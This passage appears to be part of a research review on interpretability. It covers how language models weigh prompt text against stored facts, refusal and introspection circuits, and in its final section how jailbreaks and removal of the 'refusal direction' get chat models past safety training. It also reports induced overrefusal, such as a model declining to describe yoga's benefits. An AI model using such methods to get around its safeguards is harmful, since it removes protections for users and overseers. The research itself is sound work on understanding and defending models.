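The model still recalls some facts when the subject does not contain the answer. On such prompts, strengthening the heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40%. The model can't have copied these answers from the subject, so weakening the answer copied from the prompt probably allowed the model to give a stored one. The gain is half of what Ortu and colleagues reported for the full set of prompts.

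The asymmetry that Yu and colleagues noticed has also appeared in newer models. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) steered three models with one to two billion parameters between copying and recall. They pushed each model's activations along the difference between its average activations on irrelevant passages and on passages that gave a relevant but false answer. A small push made the models copy, whether applied at the false token, the subject or the last position. Restoring recall took a push about ten times as strong, worked only at the false token, and made the text less fluent. At the best setting, the push toward recall raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy on one set of questions from near zero to 66%.

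Steering toward recall succeeded by disrupting attention to the false token. Attention to the subject then rose, as did the probability of the true answer. Although this resembles disinhibition, it can be explained without an inhibitory link between copying and recall, because attention that leaves the false token must go to other tokens. When Farahani and colleagues steered at the subject or the last position instead, copying dropped sharply and recall did not return. Their comparison between steering toward recall and steering toward copying is not quite even, because the models were instructed to copy an answer from the passage whenever they found one.

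The finding of specialised heads has generalised least well to other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false token, while many heads each contributed a little toward the true one. Switching off the head that favoured the false token, or strengthening the two that contributed most to the true one, raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of each token's final logit appeared in the last layer, so reading logits from earlier layers may have missed much of the process.

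Averages over many prompts can also hide heads that matter. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 5 of layer 24 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its average effect over all the prompts is close to zero, so a search for heads that consistently favour one kind of answer would miss it.

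## Heads that change sides in larger models

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported a cleaner split between heads in larger models than the iPhone experiments had shown in GPT-2. They used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and called a head a memory head if it contributed to the stored answer, "Paris", and a context head if it contributed to the prompt's answer, "Rome". They found both kinds in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and proposed that the two groups may act in a "mutually exclusive capacity".

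Their method, PH3, uses path patching to find these heads, then sets to zero the ones that work against the wanted answer. To score how far a head favours the prompt, the researchers patched in its output from a prompt with an unknown token in place of "Rome", froze every other head, and measured how the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" changed. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, pruning in favour of the stored capital raised the average share of answers that gave it from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning in favour of the capital in the prompt raised its share from 50.3% to 88.8%.

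These numbers are strong evidence that the two groups of heads oppose each other, but not that one suppresses the other, because they do not show whether removing one group changed what the other did. The scores cannot show this either, because the researchers computed them with the other heads frozen. Pruning the same heads also had uneven effects on other facts. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of stored answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a set of questions about countries. Jin and colleagues warned that the heads might have other functions.

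### The same head on both sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the false text becomes more persuasive. They gave Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, three kinds of prompt about capitals: one with nothing false, one with a single false sentence, and one with a paragraph that elaborated the falsehood, for instance by describing Beijing as the heart of France.

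They then zeroed the attention block or MLP in each layer, one at a time. Without a false statement in the prompt, removing almost any of these parts made the true capital less likely. With the paragraph, removing almost any of them made it more likely, and with the single sentence the results were mixed. Across the 26 layers, removing a part made the true capital more likely on all three kinds of prompt for only six attention blocks and one MLP.

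A single head could reverse its effect. The table shows how many percentage points each answer's probability changed when Li and colleagues removed one of four influential heads.

| Head removed | One false sentence: prompt's answer | One false sentence: stored answer | False paragraph: prompt's answer | False paragraph: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
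| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

After one false sentence, removing any of the four heads helped the prompt's answer, so all four were memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition. Li and colleagues call them "context heads", apparently because removing them favours the context. After the paragraph, two of the four supported the prompt's answer instead. Two heads in one model are a small sample, but the reversals are as large as the original effects.

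Removing several heads at once also helped less than expected from removing them one at a time. Given the false paragraph, Gemma-2B assigned the true capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues think that removing early heads changes what later ones do. Alternatively, each removal may also have made some third token slightly more likely, so that after ten removals it had gained probability relative to both answers. The logit difference between the two answers would have helped distinguish these explanations.

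### Two jobs in one head

Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to a "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", meaning that the same head both copies from the context and recalls stored facts, and the input determines which dominates. They construct an example in a transformer with two layers of one head each. The model has to solve two tasks that end with the same query token, $q$. In the recall task, the sequence contains a subject, and the model has to produce the answer stored for it. In the copying task, $q$ has appeared earlier, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it.

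The head in layer 1 marks every position with the token that came before it. At the final $q$, the head in layer 2 attends to positions marked with $q$ and also to subjects. Its output weights copy ordinary tokens unchanged but convert a subject into its stored answer. If a prompt contains both a subject and an earlier $q$, the head promotes two answers at once. Let $C_1$ be its attention score for the token to copy and $C_2$ its score for the subject, and let $C_3$ and $C_4$ be how strongly it writes the corresponding answers. The model copies if

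$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

and recalls if the inequality is reversed. With $C_1 = 2$ and $C_3 = 1$, copying has a strength of 7.4. With $C_2 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, recall has a strength of 5.4, so the model copies. If a different prompt raised $C_2$ to 1.5, recall would reach 9.0, and the same head would favour the stored fact.

The example also shows how removals can interfere with each other. Without the layer 1 head, the layer 2 head can no longer find the token that followed $q$, so it stops copying and only recalls. An experimenter who classified both as context heads and removed them would delete the stored answer along with the copied one. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent can produce the layer 2 head in a simplified version of this model. This makes the account plausible for Gemma-2B, but they did not analyze Gemma's reversing heads to look for the two functions.

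### Running the model twice

The steering method JUICE (short for "Just Run Twice") first chooses heads, using a stricter test than PH3. It scales each head's output up or down on four examples, in all three kinds of prompt, and discards any head whose scaling hurts the desired answer in even one of them. It keeps the best five heads in small models and the best ten in larger ones. It then runs the model on the prompt once without changes and saves those heads' outputs. On a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the heads' new outputs. In the two-layer example, subtracting the layer 2 head's saved output cancels the copying from the first run and leaves intact the recall that appears in the second.

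The next table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. The "one run" version uses the same heads as JUICE but scales their outputs directly.

| Model | Method | Nothing false | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2B | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2B | One run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2B | JUICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
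| Llama 3 8B | None | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | One run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | JUICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only capital cities, yet the same heads worked for athletes' sports and company founders. JUICE also works in the other direction, raising Gemma-2B's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% on five tests that reward following the prompt.

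The second run clearly helps, especially in Gemma-2B. In Llama 3, however, one run already gave most of the improvement over PH3 on false paragraphs, so most of the improvement came from choosing and scaling the heads differently. Although JUICE was designed around heads that change sides, it succeeds partly because a few heads have the same effect across all three kinds of prompt, and those are the heads it chooses.

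### What decides the winner, judged by answers alone

Several studies have measured only models' answers, not their internal workings. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. When the task called for GPT-5.2's own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% if an accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When the task called for the passage alone, implausible contradictions still lowered accuracy by about 31 points. Conflict mattered little when the model only had to extract a sentence. Instructions therefore change how much a model relies on each source, but they do not make it ignore either one completely.

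Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 450 factual questions to five models. Given a single contradicting sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model answered the question first and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. In this second setting, well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the contradiction for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the most popular ones, measured by Wikipedia page views. Asking the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate more, from near 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

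Jeripity Venkata interprets the first answer as activating the model's memory. But that answer also becomes part of the text, where attention heads can copy it. Jin and colleagues had found evidence of such copying in GPT-2 XL. When they supplied both a true and a false statement, the model gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, and their interventions suggested that it was copying the capital from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory. So when a model seems to favor its memory over the prompt, it may actually be copying one part of the prompt rather than another. Replacing the model's own answer with a random wrong one would help distinguish between these explanations.

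The balance between memory and context also shifts with training. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with versions that companies had trained further as assistants. Across six kinds of fact, the extra training lowered the share of answers that came from memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the "Instruct" versions and lowered it by 5.0 in the "Reasoning" versions. They conclude that this balance is not a stable property of a model.

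### How the prompt reaches stored facts

Fouilhé and colleagues converted the residual stream of the same models into token probabilities after every layer. The probabilities of the stored answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This separation shows when the outcome becomes readable, but the processing that decides it can begin much earlier.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found such an early influence in models that accept both text and images. Each of their prompts contained a false written statement, then either named the subject or showed a picture of it, and then asked a question. When they asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time for named buildings and 83% of the time for pictured ones. The gap varied with the model and the question. Gemma-3-27B had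 almost no gap, but the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had one, so size alone does not explain it.

For named subjects, the researchers blocked attention from the name's token positions to the false statement, and the models shifted strongly toward the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they also held the MLP outputs at those positions at their values from the ordinary run. Attention to the false statement therefore changes the outputs of later MLPs at the name, and those MLPs help retrieve the fact in ordinary recall.

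Blocking attention made little difference with pictures. Paraselli and colleagues argue that a model needs more layers to recognise a pictured subject, so the suppression happens too late to stop retrieval. To test this, they inserted the picture's late-layer activations into the first layer, so that the model began with a subject it had already recognised. The share of stored answers fell close to the level for names.

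This is the path from prompt to recall that the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments did not identify. It is good evidence of suppression, but the researchers measured the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so the MLPs might have been writing more of the false answer as well as less of the stored one. The experiments also tested only whether the prompt suppresses recall. Nobody has shown that strong recall weakens attention to the prompt, so there is still no evidence that the suppression is mutual.

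Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested how much the heads used for contradictory prompts overlap with those used for plain recall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they removed each of 336 heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for each task. The lists had no head in common. Removing the conflict heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on contradictory prompts and by only 0.35 on recall. Removing the recall heads lowered it by 6.79 on recall, but also by 1.90 on contradictory prompts. The logit difference on contradictory prompts is probably the lead of the prompt's answer over the stored one. If so, removing heads that supported only the stored answer should have raised it, so the recall heads apparently support both answers to some extent.

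Gupta and Gupta also took the average activation on prompts where the model followed the context and subtracted the average where it followed memory. Adding the resulting direction raised the rate of following the context from 47% to 57%. They then fine-tuned the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which made it follow the context far more often. Seven of the eight heads stayed on the list of conflict heads, and the direction barely changed, so the training seems mostly to have strengthened an existing mechanism. But the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not show whether rewards had helped form the mechanism.

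### Does the unaltered model use these directions?

Steering shows that a direction can change the answer, but an unaltered model might choose between sources in some other way. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this by changing how authoritative a claim sounds. Qwen2.5-7B accepted claims like "The grass is definitely purple" about 90% of the time, but only 14% of the time when the prompt called them an unverified rumour. They used prompts with true claims to estimate a direction that separates the two wordings. They then took matching prompts with false claims and swapped only the component along that direction between them, at eight layers.

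If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following the high- and low-authority claims, and an arrow marks a prompt that received the other's component, their measure is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

The score was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and almost zero for random directions. The formula adds the effects of two swaps, so a complete exchange would score 200%, and a single swap moved the answers on average by 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. The models use this information when they choose a source, but most of the effect of authority comes through other mechanisms.

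The directions also depended on the task. A direction learned from questions about colours closed 9% of the gap on questions about materials, while one learned on materials closed 57%. A direction transferred between facts about states and facts about countries could identify the authoritative wording almost perfectly, yet swapping along it at any single layer changed almost nothing. A preference for one source that can be read from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the preference affects the answer.

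The results are similar when two stored facts conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes a search for heads that recur across 1,000 such conflicts. Intervening on those heads had only a modest effect, especially for real-world facts. The most likely explanation is that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and the circuit that the prompt activates more strongly determines the output.

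### What could count as a contestant

In the weighted-sum version of bidding, a shard's activity depends on the context, but its bid for or against a given plan keeps the same sign. Head 3 of layer 9 in Gemma-2B does not fit this description, because it favoured the true capital after one false sentence and opposed it after a paragraph. The idea of fixed rivals could still hold if the head contains two functions, recall and copying, that each keep their side, as in the two-layer example. But then removing the head would not remove just one of them. Researchers would also need to identify each function on prompts without a conflict before using it to explain a conflict, because "the part that favours the prompt" otherwise only redescribes the answer.

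Retrieval by MLPs at the subject's position meets that requirement best. Researchers can locate it in ordinary recall, and blocking it changes which answer wins in a conflict. Copying from the prompt is also a reasonable candidate, since induction heads copy random repeated text, which involves no stored facts. The directions that Gupta and Gupta, and Shih and colleagues, found are harder to describe as contestants, because moving along them changes how much each source counts.

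The remaining competing circuits are mechanisms for producing an answer. An MLP that helps retrieve "France" for the Eiffel Tower promotes a token, and none of these experiments suggests that it represents a goal of the model.

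## Default answers that other features switch off

Copying and recall compete to determine a model's answer. Chat models can also decline to answer, and the clearest cases of one feature inhibiting another come from studies of when they do.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "Pickleball". It has no information about an athlete of that name, but such sentences usually end with a sport, so a guess is reasonable for a model trained to predict text. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku responds with an apology and an explanation that it can't find a record of him.

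### A refusal that is on by default

The researchers drew an attribution graph for the first word of the apology. Features related to sports push Haiku toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features push harder toward the apology. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active on almost any text in the chat format, and more input from "unfamiliar name" features, which seem to become active whenever a name appears. Haiku therefore declines by default, and answers only when something switches this default off.

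For a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were inactive or only weakly active. Features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which had negative edges to the "can't answer" features. As an invented example, suppose the chat format adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature and an unfamiliar name adds 2. The input is then 6 for Batkin. For Jordan, recognition removes the 2 and subtracts another 7, so the input is −3 and the feature stays off. The model then answers "Basketball" because the main competing response is suppressed.

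To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in Haiku itself. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence for the graph than the changes in its other features, because the method guarantees that features before a chosen layer respond as the graph predicts.

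Activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, and most of the interesting effects appeared only when the researchers made features much more active than they normally are. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments are good evidence that this inhibition exists, but they don't show how often Haiku relies on it.

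### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, but more weakly. In terms of the invented numbers, recognizing Karpathy's name might subtract only 5 from the initial 6, leaving an input of 1, too little to outweigh a plausible title. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

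The researchers ran the reverse test with a question about Josh Batson, a member of their team. Haiku normally responded that it could not confidently name a paper by him, and none of the known-answer features were active. Activating them lowered the activity of the "can't answer" features and made Haiku name a nonexistent paper, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. The known-answer features lower the activity of the features they inhibit, whereas GPT-2's copy-suppressing heads cancel what earlier heads wrote.

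The Karpathy case suggests that familiarity with a person can switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a related difficulty in training models to refuse. After training on 1,000 false answers that drew on associations with the subject, a model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. With training on false answers that lacked such associations, the refusal rate on these questions was 28%. The study attributes this to how much the models' internal states vary on familiar subjects. A signal that marks familiar subjects as answerable would make the problem worse, but the study did not test for one.

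Other features can also strengthen the default. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a preliminary example from a single attribution graph. When a prompt told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, Haiku said it didn't know, although it answered correctly without that instruction. Features for speaking as a child increased the activity of "I don't know" features. So did a feature for hard problems, which was inactive when the "preschool student" was asked for the square root of 25 and answered. The default's activity therefore depends on the role Haiku is playing as well as on its knowledge.

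### Recognition also affects recall

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found directions in Google's Gemma 2 models for familiar and unfamiliar names. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active almost only on one group. The best features worked across all four types of entity. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

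Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, although it made the model invent facts about a fictional basketball player. In Haiku, activating the known-answer features was effective, but activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not. The steering in Gemma was very strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream, so normalisation alone could reduce the contribution of everything else by more than half. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

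The same directions also affected recall. Certain late heads normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Failing to recognise a name can therefore suppress recall as well as promote an apology. The graphs of Haiku could not have shown this effect because they hold attention fixed.

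In both models, the inhibition comes from features that register whether a name is familiar, so these findings don't show that recall and refusal suppress each other. If familiarity strengthens recall and weakens refusal, one will rise as the other falls even when neither affects the other. To show mutual suppression, researchers would have to strengthen the refusal features without changing recognition and see whether recall weakened, then strengthen the recall features in the same way and see whether refusal weakened.

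Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the directions controlled refusals in the version Google later fine-tuned for chat. Fine-tuning probably linked refusal to a mechanism the model already had for recognising names.

### Where refusal looks more like a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different pattern in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, they took the highest logit for a word that begins an answer and subtracted the highest logit for a word that begins an admission of ignorance. They split this margin into contributions from attention heads and MLPs. Contributions toward answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The main contributions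 toward abstaining came later and were often too small to outweigh them. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

This looks like the opposite of Haiku's default refusal, but the two findings come from different measurements. Nguyen and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which would credit later components with the effect of an early "can't answer" feature that acted through them. Many of their questions were also unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name, such as a missing document.

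Their decomposition is a sum, so by itself it shows only that components push in opposite directions. The ablations suggest that the components don't simply add up. Removing components labelled as promoting an answer turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. Simple addition would suggest the reverse. The labelling explains part of this result. A component gets the label if it contributes more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, which can be true even if it pushes toward abstention on both. These results neither support nor exclude a default that other features inhibit.

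### "Do you detect an injected thought?"

A second case of one feature inhibiting another comes from an experiment that tests whether a model notices changes to its activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-3-27B that they would inject a thought on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, they added a vector for a concept at layer 37 of 62. They made the vector for "bread", for example, by taking the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injection on 38% of the trials that had one and on none of the others. The detection rate ranged from 0% for "silk" to 100% for "garlic".

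The researchers used transcoders to look for features that pushed the first word of the response toward "No". They call the 200 strongest "gate" features. The top gate, in layer 45, is usually active just before an emphatic "no" in ordinary text. It was most active without an injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger, whether they added or subtracted the concept vector.

A single feature can't easily produce this pattern, because it responds to movement in one direction. Earlier features can produce it together. If one responds to a positive injection strength $s$, another responds to a negative one, and both inhibit a gate that has a resting activity of $b$, then the gate's activity is

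$$g(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; b - c\max(0,s) - c\max(0,-s)\bigr) = \max(0,\; b - c|s|)$$

where $c$ is the strength of the inhibition. Macar and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of such earlier features, which they call "evidence carriers". Most are in the layers just after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections or changes of topic in informal text.

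When the researchers removed the carriers' response to the injection, the top gate's activity roughly doubled across six concepts, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. They had picked these carriers partly because removing them raised the gate's activity, so an increase was expected. The size of the increase is more informative, and so is the small effect of removing features with weak links to the gate. Two other gates behaved the same way.

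### Turning the gates back on

Macar and colleagues next reset each gate to its level on a trial without an injection. They call this "ablating" the gates, but it turned them back on, because the injection had lowered their activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers also did the reverse, giving features on a trial without an injection the activity they would have had with one.

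| Features changed | Injected trials, features reset to uninjected level | Uninjected trials, features set to injected level |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (promote "No") | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | The model reports an injection up to 25.1% of the time |
| Evidence carriers | Detection falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| The 200 features that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero |

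Fewer than 200 gates had a larger effect than about 441,000 carriers. The features that promote "Yes" had no measurable causal effect, although some responded to the injection. To the extent that these features decide the answer, it therefore depends on whether the push toward "No" remains.

This one-way release of a default does not require two equal rivals. The carriers are mostly in earlier layers than the gates, so the gates cannot inhibit them in return. Haiku's known-answer features likewise inhibit its "can't answer" features, with no sign of the reverse. Both are cases of disinhibition, which is also the mechanism by which the brain selects actions in one model of the basal ganglia.

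The gates explain only part of the model's behaviour. The correlation between the top gate's activity and detection was −0.228, so that gate accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection. The two other gates account for about 7% and 11%. A statistical model using 4,500 features predicted 62% of the variation across concepts, so the relevant information is spread across many features. Turning the gates down without an injection also produced fewer reports than a real injection did.

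The gates had less influence on naming the concept than on detecting the injection. When the researchers started the model's response with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% after they reset the gates. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly found that priming a model helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection.

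Macar and colleagues analysed the gates on one question that invites a "yes" or "no", so it is uncertain how far the circuit extends beyond that question. Detection survived some changes of wording, but the model gave more false reports when asked only whether it noticed anything unusual. False reports also depended on the trial number in the prompt. There were none for trials numbered 1 to 10, but "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect a thought about apples.

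### How training creates the default

The Gemma-3-27B base model, which has no assistant training, reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about equally often on trials with one. Its gate activity also fell much less than the chat model's. Some of that difference could come from using the chat model's transcoders for both models, but removing whole MLP layers, which requires no transcoder, gave a similar result. In the chat model, the layer 45 MLP stood out, and removing its response to the injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No layer stood out in the base model.

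The open model OLMo-3.1-32B helps show when the ability appears, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. The base version and the version trained to imitate good answers both gave many false reports, which nearly disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When Macar and colleagues ran DPO themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false-positive rate by 14.4 percentage points. The gap was only 0.6 points when they randomised which answer in each pair was preferred. Pairs from any single subject area, including mathematics, had some effect, so the data did not have to concern introspection. The researchers do not know why this training produces the gates.

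The model's reports can also be changed by means other than the gates. The researchers trained a vector for this purpose and added it at layer 29, which raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 points without any false reports. The vector lowered the top gate's activity, but features in the last few layers then contributed more.

### Removing refusal

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. They removed the refusal direction, whose strength largely determines whether a chat model refuses, from Gemma-3-27B. Detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers had halved the injection strength because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths, so the starting rate is lower than in the gate experiments.

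Detection also improved in four other models, although in OLMo the gain was small and appeared only in some settings. Removing random directions of the same size usually did not help. Training on pairs of answers that favoured affirming internal states over denying them also raised detection and added few false reports.

The researchers conclude that refusal "inhibits" detection, but the results would fit equally well if refusal merely opposed it, adding the same push toward "No" on every trial without weakening the evidence of an injection. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever an internal score passes a threshold, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width with and without an injection. To raise detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, the threshold must fall by about 1.6 standard deviations. The same fall would raise a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 7.3%, and a rate of 0.1% could easily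 have been measured as zero.

Refusal does not seem to work mainly through the gates. The gates still responded to injections as usual after the researchers removed the refusal direction. In OLMo, DPO also produced the ability without any safety data. Refusal and the gates may simply both make "No" a more likely answer.

A direction for refusing harmful requests could plausibly affect other denials. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63%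 accurate on safety refusals. The study did not include questions about a model's internal states, so the link to introspection is still a guess.

### Heads with a similar role

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for what controls such reports without using transcoders or a second model to judge the answers. They showed three smaller models ten labelled words, injected a vector at one word or at none, and asked for that word's label or "none". Average accuracy on injected trials ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing a position at random.

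In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. Resetting the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. When the two groups received outputs from injections at different positions, the models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

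These results support a separate control over whether to report, but they do not show that it works by inhibition. Resetting the gate heads might restore a push toward "none", as resetting Gemma's gate features does, or it might only remove a push toward reporting. "None" is also not a reliable default. With the digit labels in random order, Llama 3.1 8B answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

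Researchers also disagree about what the models detect. Zou and colleagues argue that the models do not respond to just any disturbance, because random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than no injection at all. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried prompts that push a model toward a concept without altering its activations. Four models often mistook these prompts for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Evidence of an unusual state, whatever its cause, may therefore switch off the default "No" without a separate representation of the model's own processing.

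## Interventions on refusal during jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests that the models could fulfil, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. If refusal and compliance come from separate mechanisms, studying a successful jailbreak may show whether one mechanism inhibits the other or only outweighs it.

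*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that many attacks work through "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Some attacks pair a harmful request with a harmless instruction to reply in a style that doesn't suit a refusal. Following instructions and writing plausible text then both favour complying. GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful replies in control versions of two such attacks, which kept the form of the attacks but removed the conflict.

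Wei and colleagues also described attacks that involve no competition. A model learns to read many unusual kinds of text, but its safety training covers only some of them. A request in a form that the safety training missed triggers no tendency to refuse, so the attack doesn't have to overcome one. Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts in the study, so a high success rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

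The study measured only the model's replies. The objectives it describes are part of training, and a network trained on three objectives could still learn a single policy with no competing mechanisms. To find out whether two mechanisms push in different directions on the same prompt, researchers have to change something inside the model.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, averaged them again over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

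$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gave one candidate vector for each pair of layer and token position between the instruction and the reply. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the chosen direction from the residual stream reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe replies. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but scores on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, fell consistently.

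These experiments are strong evidence that the direction promotes refusal, but they do not identify anything that competes with it. A model without the direction may comply simply because it answers by default. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. It also affects more than responses to harmful requests, since removing it from Gemma-3-27B made that model report injected thoughts more often.

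The researchers then examined how one attack affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. The attack adds a string of characters after a harmful request, which makes the model comply. Across 128 harmful requests, activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction, both with no added string and with a random string of the same length as the attack. With the attack string, the alignment fell to about the level seen for harmless requests.

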